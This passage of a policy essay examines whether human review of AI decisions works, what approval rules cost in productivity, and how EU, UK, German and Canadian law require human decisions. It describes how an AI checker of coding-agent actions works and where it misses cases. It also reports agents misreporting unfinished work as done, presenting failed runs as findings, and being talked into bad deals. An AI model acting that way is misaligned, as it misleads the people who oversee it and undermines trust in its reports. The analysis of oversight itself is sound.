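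Measuring differences in standard deviations makes it possible to compare tasks with different scoring systems. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes several clinical trials that fit this pattern, in which physicians with AI did not reliably outperform AI alone.

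A council whose officers are better than its AI might therefore lose accuracy by showing them the AI's advice, and a council with a better AI might lose accuracy by letting officers change the AI's decisions. But whichever does better alone is a demanding benchmark, because organisations often don't know in advance which that will be, and picking the higher of two uncertain scores afterwards makes the winner look slightly better than it is. Results also varied widely between studies and were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues consider that last finding exploratory.

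A more important limitation is that these experiments measure average performance, while organisations often want an approver mainly to prevent rare disasters. An approver who makes ordinary decisions slightly worse may be well worth having if she stops one deletion of a live database. To find out whether she would, an organisation has to test her on a similar case.

### Rules that assume review works

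*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required human input to be "meaningful", a term with no settled legal meaning. Green argues that the research supports none of these approaches. An agency can avoid a rule against solely automated decisions by adding someone to rubber-stamp them. People with real discretion often use it badly. Explanations, which are supposed to make oversight meaningful, can increase people's trust in wrong answers.

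Green's second objection is that such rules make faulty systems easier to adopt. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Requiring officers to check each match gave the department a reason to keep using software it should probably have rejected, and someone to blame when it failed. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) finds a similar risk in Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide on welfare benefits. According to a public register, the caseworker has the final say, which the study calls a "comforting but shaky reassurance".

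Green also points out that governments buy algorithms because they predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes. That is a problem, but a less accurate person can still catch errors if she has information the system lacks, as the best bail judges did. For example, an officer who phones a claimant may learn that an employer entered the wrong dates. Green's own evidence includes an evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

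Green proposes that a government agency justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the system without approval. He does not conclude that governments should ban algorithms or let them decide alone. Green is right to put the burden of proof on the agency. Later studies have mostly strengthened his doubts about reviewers, so a rule that only requires a person's approval should not count as evidence of safety.

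### Can an AI checker replace the person?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode checked the agent's actions at launch. The agent could read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. For riskier actions, a classifier received the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent could not use them to persuade it to approve. A fast first stage erred on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage re-examined whatever the first had blocked. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system referred the decision to a person.

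The detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms, because a checker that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

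Such mistakes matter because the agent and its checker may misread the same instruction in the same way. Anthropic uses one Claude model to check another. A checker from a different company might help, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that models from different families can still make similar errors. People's mistakes aren't fully independent of the checker's either. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of them. They should have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Requiring the tester's approval as well as the classifier's would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

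Someone also has to write the checker's rules, and in a firm that should be whoever is responsible for the losses. Anthropic supplies a fixed template and more than twenty default rules about what to block, and customers can change which systems count as trusted, what the classifier blocks and which exceptions it allows. The defaults suit software development, so a shop that used a similar checker for refunds would need its own rule about a £10,000 payment. Leaving the rules to individual users may not work well. When Yan's participants could set standing rules for categories such as spending or deleting, they chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them. They blocked less than participants who reviewed each action separately.

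A checker of this kind also does not detect work that an agent leaves undone. Suppose an agent has to compare 200 refund claims with delivery records, can't find the records for 30, and reports that it has finished. A manager who reads only the report has no reason to object. Anthropic's classifier would not catch the omission either, because it looks for dangerous actions and does not receive the results of the agent's searches. To find the omission, the manager needs a log that the agent did not write.

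For routine commands, a tested software checker is probably safer than a person who has stopped reading, and fewer interruptions also save time. Anthropic says its classifier is "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. But under the usual definition, an agent is fully autonomous if only software approves its actions, so a ban on full autonomy would forbid relying on the checker alone, even though it stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for the human review that the ban would allow.

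### When review works

People review better when they have fewer decisions to make. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that agents should take low-risk actions freely, ask before taking risky ones and be barred from some actions entirely. For example, a shop might let its agent pay refunds up to £50, require an employee to approve larger ones and give the agent no access to the payroll. The employee would then see a handful of cases a day, and a higher proportion of them would have something wrong.

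Reviewers need enough time for those cases. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, the benefits officer who receives 300 refusals a day can check only 30, and the office needs ten officers to check them all. The office may decide that this costs too much, but then it should not describe her signature as a safeguard. Difficulty matters too, because people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education.

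Reviewers also need information that does not come from the system they are checking, such as a claimant's payslips or a phone call to her employer. Having a reviewer decide before she sees the AI's recommendation can help protect her judgement. Green considers this promising, but it takes nearly as long as deciding without AI, so an office might do it only for a sample of cases. A second opinion can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT, some of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

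A reviewer must be able to refuse without being penalised. If her manager counts refusals as delays, her formal authority has little effect. She also needs options besides approving or rejecting an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Amazon's platform for building agents can hand an action back to a person, who changes the details before it runs.

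Finally, the organisation has to measure whether its reviewers catch mistakes. The Parliament Magazine has published an argument that the EU's AI Act should require such tests. An office can do this by planting errors, as airports do when they insert false images of weapons into luggage scans. Suppose it adds 50 wrong refusals to the queue over a month, blocks them from taking effect and finds that officers catch 40. Their detection rate is about 80%, with a plausible range from 67% to 89%. If they catch only seven, the review provides very little protection. Planting errors also gives reviewers more reason to keep looking, because there is something to find. But an office can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. The Australian officials who adopted income averaging, for example, would not have included it in such a test.

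## How much productivity would restrictions cost?

Taking people out of a process saves time and money. Agents that don't have to wait for approval can work through the night, and one employee can run several at once. Blake says that queues for human review can stretch a task from milliseconds to hours, and that the cost of reviewers grows roughly in line with the number of transactions. An autonomous system costs more to design and test, but each extra transaction then costs almost nothing.

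A rule requiring human approval gives up only some of these savings, because AI can still do most of the work. Suppose the shop from the kettle example gets 1,000 refund requests a day, and a clerk without AI needs six minutes for each, or 100 hours in total. If AI prepares every case and an employee spends one minute approving it, the work takes employees about 17 hours, so AI still saves about 83 hours a day. Removing the approval step would save the other 17.

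However, a one-minute check may not catch much. If a proper check takes five minutes, the shop needs 83 hours a day for approvals, and the rule uses up most of what the AI saved. The productivity loss also grows as AI improves, because once the agent prepares refunds faster than employees can approve them, making it even faster doesn't increase the shop's output.

### What coding agents gain without approval prompts

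Anthropic provides the most direct figure for the productivity gain from removing human approval. Its auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's approval prompts with an AI checker. Anthropic reports that, among customers on its team and enterprise plans, people who used auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests (sets of proposed code changes). If auto mode caused the whole difference, it cut the time per pull request by a fifth.

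Auto mode may not have caused the 25% increase in pull requests. These users chose it, and people who adopt a new feature early probably already use agents more. Anthropic mentions no adjustment for this. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their value, since a developer can split one change into two. But the figure could also be too low. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started in a mode that skips permission checks, so some of the other users probably weren't approving much either. Developers who had been approving every action might gain more than 25%.

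*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. This figure and the 25% figure cover different groups of users, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, the gap between them suggests that approval prompts took up much less of the working day than their number implies. Developers still have to decide what to build, and somebody has to read the result.

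Agents also stop for reasons other than permission. In its February study, Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of cases). It stopped to clarify a vague request in 13% of cases, to ask for passwords or other access in 12%, and to get approval or confirmation in 11%. A firm that no longer required approval would still have most of these interruptions.

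Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session to 3.3 times, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Less intervention is therefore compatible with better results, but it may not have caused them. Anthropic released stronger models during those months, and a stronger model both succeeds more often and needs less help.

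### Approval at the end of the job

In several firms that Anthropic describes, people still approve the work, but they do it later. Adobe's engineers receive finished pull requests for review. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, agents run experiments overnight and have their proposed changes ready by morning. Kai Zhou, an engineer there, told Vorwerck that one agent had worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. He often runs three or four sessions at once.

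How much a restriction would reduce productivity depends heavily on which step a person has to approve. Requiring approval before every command would end this way of working, but requiring it before new code reaches customers would slow these firms very little, because they already do this.

Some users go back to manual approval for riskier work. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, checks each action by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. Zhou reviews what the agent writes about other people's code before it goes out. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they may be more careful than most, but their habits suggest that restricting only a few sensitive actions would reduce productivity only slightly.

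It is unclear how much of this applies to other work. Blake says that autonomous systems finish multi-step transactions "substantially faster" than supervised ones, but gives no measurements. Programming also has the advantage over many jobs that its output can remain a draft until someone accepts it, so an agent can write and test code all night without affecting a customer. A refund has no draft stage, because the only important action is the payment. Moving approval to the end would therefore save the shop little, and the shop would have to choose between reviewing payments and letting them go through unreviewed.

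### Can AI run the whole job?

Removing people saves money only if the AI's work is good enough to use. Anthropic tested this in 2025 with Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold some goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. In a second phase, with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money, though people could still talk Claude into considering bad deals.

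Larger tests give a better idea of what AI can currently do. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours per project. An agent does each project from start to finish, and human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional produced. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

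When the index appeared, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects acceptably. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or about 38 of 240 projects, less than eight months later. Newer models have come out since and probably do better. But a client who used Claude Fable 5 unattended would have received substandard work on about five projects in six, and would have had to check them all to find the good ones.

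Results are better on some office work, though still not good enough to use unchecked. Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, tested models on jobs its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. It describes this as "still a failed task" because someone has to find and fix the rest. In November, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

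One of the October failures shows why such work needs a knowledgeable reader. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these blanks as an important finding about the models' abilities, which would have misled anyone who read only the report's conclusions.

On the other hand, Epoch AI dropped one task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that step. A general ban on unattended work reduces productivity only slightly while people have to repair the results anyway. The loss becomes large for each kind of task once AI can do it reliably, which may happen years earlier for charts than for research plans.

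Results in longer simulations depend heavily on the model. The ORGWorld benchmark gives agents a simulated nine-hour working day in which their duties change and they have to follow the organisation's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models tested completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026).

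High scores on tests of this kind wouldn't prove that AI can replace a whole job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests and found their tasks well defined and relatively self-contained. Ordinary jobs also include working out what a client wants and noticing when a task no longer needs doing.

### What a 27-hour time horizon means

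METR's time horizons can give a more optimistic impression. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, and the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). At that pace it would grow about tenfold in a year.

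Succeeding half the time isn't enough for unattended work. A firm can't tell which half of the results to use without checking them, and if a job needs five such tasks in a row, all five will succeed only about 3% of the time. Models reach higher success rates only on much shorter tasks. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing tasks of about 14.5 hours, but an 80% chance only for tasks of about one hour. Even an 80% success rate would be far too low for a system that pays refunds.

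A 50% success rate is much more useful when software can check the result. A developer can run the agent again until its code passes the tests, which takes two attempts on average if each has a 50% chance of passing. Retrying works only if the tests are good and failed attempts do no damage, so it wouldn't fix the problem if an agent had sent 400 customers the wrong bill.

The growth of time horizons is also hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. An increase in time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

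Performance on a company's own work can be much worse than on benchmarks. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, according to figures that OpenAI published in November and Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving the software that runs finished models. A firm that knew only the 46% average might supervise the checks too closely and the programming too little.

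Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is enormous. He extends METR's results using other benchmark scores and estimates a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026. He calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the horizon in Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes and nine minutes. Critics have questioned the index behind his extrapolation and pointed to impossible tasks in the companies' data, which would lower success rates however good the model was. The exact ratios are therefore doubtful, but a large gap would also be consistent with Epoch AI's results.

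Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who study the limits on AI's effects, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) reports that in their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One cause of the gap is that developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers, which is harder when nobody can quickly check an answer.

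This means restrictions would reduce productivity less than time horizons suggest. Software can often check the results that are easy to check, so requiring a person there wastes a lot of time. AI is weaker at work whose results are hard to check, and firms have more reason to involve people in that work anyway. Kapoor and colleagues also expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than AI's abilities do. If they are right, many firms can't yet use the autonomy that a restriction would deny them. But an unnecessary approval rule would itself slow that change.

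### When does review pay for itself?

A simple rule compares the losses that review prevents with what it costs. Review pays when:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that an action is harmful, d is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, L is the loss from one harmful action, and c is the cost of reviewing an action, including any delay. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and each harmful action costs $10,000, the expected loss is $10 per action, which is the most that review can save. The table shows how much of that $10 different reviewers would save, and how long each could spend on an action if their time costs $60 an hour and the delay costs nothing.

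| Review | Share of harmful actions caught | Value per action | Longest worthwhile check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers in Anthropic's experiment | 13.6% | $1.36 | 82 seconds |
| A very good reviewer | 90% | $9.00 | 9 minutes |
| The same testers, added to the AI checker | 0.6% more | $0.06 | 3 seconds |

The last row matters most for firms that already use an AI checker. The testers caught very few commands that the checker missed, so a second approval from them would be worth about six cents. A firm should judge a reviewer by what she catches that its other safeguards miss, which can be far less than she would catch alone.

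The shop can use the same rule to decide which refunds to review. Suppose a check takes six minutes and costs £1.50 in wages, 1% of refunds are wrong, and the employee catches 60% of those. Checks would then catch mistakes in 0.6% of refunds, so review would save more than it costs on refunds above £250 (£1.50 divided by 0.6%). Below that, review would cost more than it saved, even though some mistaken refunds would go through without it.

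The result depends on the accuracy of the estimates. If the true chance of harm is one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, every value in the table falls by nine-tenths. A firm also needs to measure the reviewer's catch rate at her normal workload.

Averages can also hide the few actions that could do the most damage. Anthropic says its checker once stopped Claude from shutting down training jobs on hundreds of the company's processors. If one action in 100,000 would cost a firm $10 million, the expected loss is $100 per action, ten times the figure used to calculate the table. The firm would do better to identify the actions that could cause a disaster and review those carefully than to spend 82 seconds reviewing every action.

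The rule leaves out false alarms. Refusing a harmless action also costs the firm money, because the agent has to find another way or the customer gives up. If a reviewer wrongly refuses 2% of harmless actions and each refusal costs $20, false alarms cost about 40 cents per action. The value of the 13.6% reviewer then falls from $1.36 to 96 cents.

Harm to outsiders is a more serious omission, because a firm may count only its own losses. When the shop wrongly refuses a £40 refund, it keeps the money, so by its own accounts, reviewing refusals prevents no loss. Liability can correct this, but only when the people harmed realise that something went wrong and can prove it.

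Some losses, such as deaths, have no sensible price, and nobody can estimate the probability of some others. Leaving these losses out of the calculation wrongly treats them as zero. Whether a harm can be undone is therefore a better guide for these decisions than an invented price.

### Why a firm may drop review that is worth having

A numerical example illustrates the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Two insurers use AI to assess claims and pay people to review every refusal. Review costs £4 per claim. Without it, the AI would wrongly refuse one more claim in every 100, and each affected claimant would lose £1,000 on average. Review therefore costs £4 per claim and prevents an average of £10 of harm per claim.

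If one insurer drops review, it saves £4 per claim and can charge less. Customers see the lower price but can't see how many valid claims the insurer refuses, so some switch. The other insurer then has to drop review too or lose business. Once both have done so, neither has an advantage. Customers pay slightly less for insurance, but claimants lose £10 for every £4 the insurers save.

A common rule removes the advantage of dropping review. Each insurer still pays £4 per claim, but so does its rival, so neither loses customers by being careful. The rule has to cover everyone who sells to the same customers, including foreign firms, and it has to require effective review. If it requires only a signature, insurers can cut costs by rushing the review, and competition will lower its quality even though staff still sign off every claim.

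This case for a common rule is strongest when outsiders bear the harm. A firm that bears its own losses has good reason to keep worthwhile review whatever its rivals do, but that reason can weaken when disasters are rare. If a firm without review has a 5% chance of a ruinous failure each year, it has about a 60% chance of avoiding one for ten years. During that time it has lower costs than rivals that keep review, and their shareholders may ask why they are paying for reviewers who never seem to prevent anything. Public bodies have no rivals in this sense, but a council under pressure to cut its budget faces much the same temptation to drop review.

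A common rule that requires every insurer to keep human reviewers would also prevent any insurer from showing that claimants would do better without them. Kapoor and colleagues warn that protecting existing arrangements can become a goal in itself. They give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. Once AI is better at a job, a rule that keeps people in charge costs money and also leads to mistakes that the AI would have avoided.

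## Where does the law already require a human to decide?

Competing insurers need a common rule before they can all afford careful review, and several governments already require human involvement in certain decisions. The laws discussed here mostly cover decisions that can leave somebody without a job, a loan or medical treatment, and none bans fully autonomous AI in general. They differ widely in what the human has to do and when.

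### Suspending a courier

The strictest rule protects people who get their work through an app, such as couriers and drivers. Under Article 10(5) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract "shall be taken by a human being". The same applies to any other decision that harms the worker as much. There are no exceptions, so a platform can't leave the decision to software even if the worker consents or her contract allows it. The rule covers employees and self-employed workers, and applies to platforms based outside the EU if people do the work inside it.

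Suppose a delivery platform's fraud software flags a courier on a Friday evening for faking photographs of her deliveries. The software may gather the evidence and recommend a suspension, but a person has to decide. If nobody with that job is on duty, the courier keeps working until somebody is. Cutting off her orders without telling her would probably count as a restriction too, but sending her slightly worse orders probably would not, so software can still make many of the decisions that determine her income. For those decisions, the platform only has to tell her that it uses such software, describe the main factors, and explain a decision if she asks.

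The directive also protects the people who oversee the software. A platform must employ enough of them, with the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the power to override automated decisions. It may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing that job. Without this protection, a manager who has promised to reduce fraud could replace an employee who overturns too many suspensions. Even with it, the employee might struggle to prove why she lost her job. When a courier presents facts suggesting that a platform dropped her for using her rights, the platform must prove it had another reason, but the directive does not expressly extend this rule to overseers.

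The European Parliament and Council added rights that apply after the decision. The courier must receive written reasons by the day her suspension takes effect. She can ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the suspension infringed her rights, the platform must reverse it or, where that is impossible, compensate her. It must then prevent similar decisions, if necessary by no longer using the system. Data protection authorities enforce these rules as far as they concern personal data, and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, which is the highest level in EU data protection law.

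EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass the national laws that put the directive into effect, and it is not yet clear how many of the 27 did so in time. Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive*, an article for the employment law firm Littler written before the deadline, reported that the work was still at an early stage and that many countries had not published draft laws. Until a country implements the directive, a worker there generally can't enforce it against a private company. She can ask a court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive, but otherwise she has to rely on older and weaker rules.

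Some of the directive's checks also depend on representatives, whom many couriers don't have. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers, with the workers' representatives taking part. Parekh and Bell point out that Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in January 2026 that a delivery area run only through an app can't have its own works council, the body that usually represents German employees. Ireland has historically had few such bodies.

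### Significant decisions about anyone

Outside platform work, the main EU rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Since 2018 it has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links such decisions to an €825 million fine on Uber.

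Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a significant decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

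These exceptions let human review come after the decision instead of before it. If a bank can show that automation is necessary for its loan contracts, it may refuse an applicant automatically, as long as an employee reviews her case when she asks. A fully autonomous AI system can therefore comply with Article 22. If only the GDPR protected the courier, the platform could argue that automatic suspensions were necessary for its contract with her, suspend her on Friday evening and have someone read her complaint on Monday. The directive requires someone to consider her case before she loses any work.

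### When a score counts as the decision

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having software produce only a score, which another company's staff then use to decide. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on such an arrangement in December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated the probability that an applicant would repay a loan, and a lender had refused the loan after seeing the result. When the applicant asked for details, SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of its method but withheld the rest as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the decisions.

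The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case said a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the applicant an explanation, and the lender could not fully do so because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies whether or not the person objects.

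The ruling matters beyond credit. Suppose a software company sells benefits offices an AI system that rates each claim, and officers refuse nearly everyone with a low rating. Even though its product only makes recommendations, the supplier can no longer be confident that Article 22 applies only to the offices. Article 22 may also apply to an office whose staff only sign off on the result.

But the court did not set a threshold for "strongly", and one would be hard to set, because a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether officers read the cases. A court has to find out how they reach their decisions.

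### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal replaced the article's opening right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make such decisions where one of the three exceptions applies. Under the proposal, automation can also be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

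EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights organisations, objected that the new wording turned a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The three exceptions and the right to human intervention afterwards remain, which limits the effect of the change. But courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, so the new wording could still affect doubtful cases.

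The wording about contracts would probably matter more. Given enough staff, humans could make almost any loan decision, so on a very strict reading automation is never necessary and the contract exception would almost never apply. European regulators are less strict. They accept that automation may be necessary when, for example, an employer receives tens of thousands of job applications, but they say an organisation should first consider less intrusive methods. The Commission's text would make it much easier for a bank with 200 applications a week to justify automated refusals. EDRi is right that this would give organisations considerably more freedom to automate.

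The proposal then went to the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states negotiate. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) concluded that the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. By May, some of them seem to have returned. A later draft from the Council of the EU (2026) kept the right not to be subject to automated decisions, which would answer EDRi's first objection. But its explanatory text appears to allow an organisation to automate a decision fully even when a human could make it, which was the more important change.

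The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes their decisions on the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and security incident reporting, but does not mention Article 22. It is therefore unsafe to assume either that the Council left the article unchanged or that it adopted the wording from May.

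Neither version is law. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, which expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and every line could change before then. The original Article 22 and the ruling on credit scores still apply.

### Britain's more permissive rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose changes to those rules took effect in February 2026, an organisation may make most kinds of significant decision about people solely by automated means. It no longer needs a contract, a specific law or the person's explicit consent. It must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

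The old prohibition largely remains for decisions that use sensitive data. A British employer can now let AI reject job applicants without arguing that automation is necessary, as long as the system does not use information about their health, ethnicity or religion. A benefits office that decides disability claims uses health data, so it still needs either the claimant's explicit consent or a justification based on law and substantial public interest.

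Critics objected to the bill while Parliament was debating it. The Computer Weekly opinion article *Regulating automated decision-making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill* argued that the rules needed amending because software may already be deciding who gets a loan or a job. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones said the bill removed the general prohibition and left individuals to enforce their rights. He said companies should instead have to show why automation is permissible.

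His objection is strong. If an employer's AI wrongly rejects 500 applicants and one in ten asks for a human review, 450 mistakes remain even if every review is perfect. The proportion who ask could be even lower, because people who don't get an interview rarely know whether they deserved one. However, the old rule didn't guarantee that anyone would catch these mistakes either, because an employer could comply by having a tired recruiter approve each rejection.

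In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for much more. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes the law on AI as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them. The committee wants a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It also thinks developers can too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify the risks. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions. The government is not obliged to accept any of these proposals.

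The committee's examples of harm include AI systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause and systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities. A manager or prison officer may well make the final decision in such cases, so a rule about solely automated decisions might not cover them. The SCHUFA ruling might have helped, but it came after Brexit and does not bind British courts, although they may take it into account. In UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), Alex Sobel, who chairs the committee, says that people should "know when AI is being used in the decisions that affect" them, which would include decisions that AI only influences.

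### Public decisions that involve judgement

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a public authority to fully automate a decision only if a law permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor room for assessment. An authority has discretion when it may choose what to do once it has established the facts. It has room for assessment when it must apply a standard on which reasonable officials could differ, as when an examiner grades an essay.

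Suppose a town must issue a parking permit to everyone who lives in a certain street and has paid the fee. If a law allows it, software can issue the permits, because each application has one right answer. If the town may also grant permits to non-residents "in cases of hardship", an official has to decide those applications. When software decides, the authority must still consider relevant facts the applicant raises that the automated process would miss.

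This test does not depend on how good the software is. A modern language model could read a hardship application and write a sensible answer, perhaps a better one than some officials would, but section 35a would still forbid it to decide. That makes the rule predictable and hard to evade with optimistic test results. Even if AI becomes better than officials at judging hardship, the rule will stay as strict unless lawmakers change it. They can do this one field at a time, and separate laws on taxes and social benefits already set their own conditions for automation.

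A decision without discretion can still be badly wrong. The income averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme was simple arithmetic that left officials nothing to judge, so it is the kind of decision the German test allows to be automated. The requirement that a law permit the automation might have led someone to examine the method earlier, but only if lawmakers had checked the calculation as well as the principle.

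In Canada's federal government, whether a human must decide depends on the decision's likely impact. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to complete a questionnaire about each system, and the answers place the system at one of four impact levels. A system at the two lower levels, where effects on people are modest and usually reversible, may decide without direct human involvement. A human must make the final decision at the two higher levels, where effects are serious and hard or impossible to reverse. The directive also covers systems that only assist officials, so a department can't avoid the assessment by having someone approve the results.

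The Canadian approach comes closer than the German one to measuring what is at stake for the person, since a decision can be simple to make and still ruin someone. But the department that wants the system also answers the questionnaire, and a slightly generous answer about reversibility could move the system below the level at which a human must decide. The directive generally requires departments to publish the results, which gives outsiders some chance to object. It is also an internal government policy, not a statute, and does not bind provinces or private companies.

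### Refusing treatment and dismissing workers

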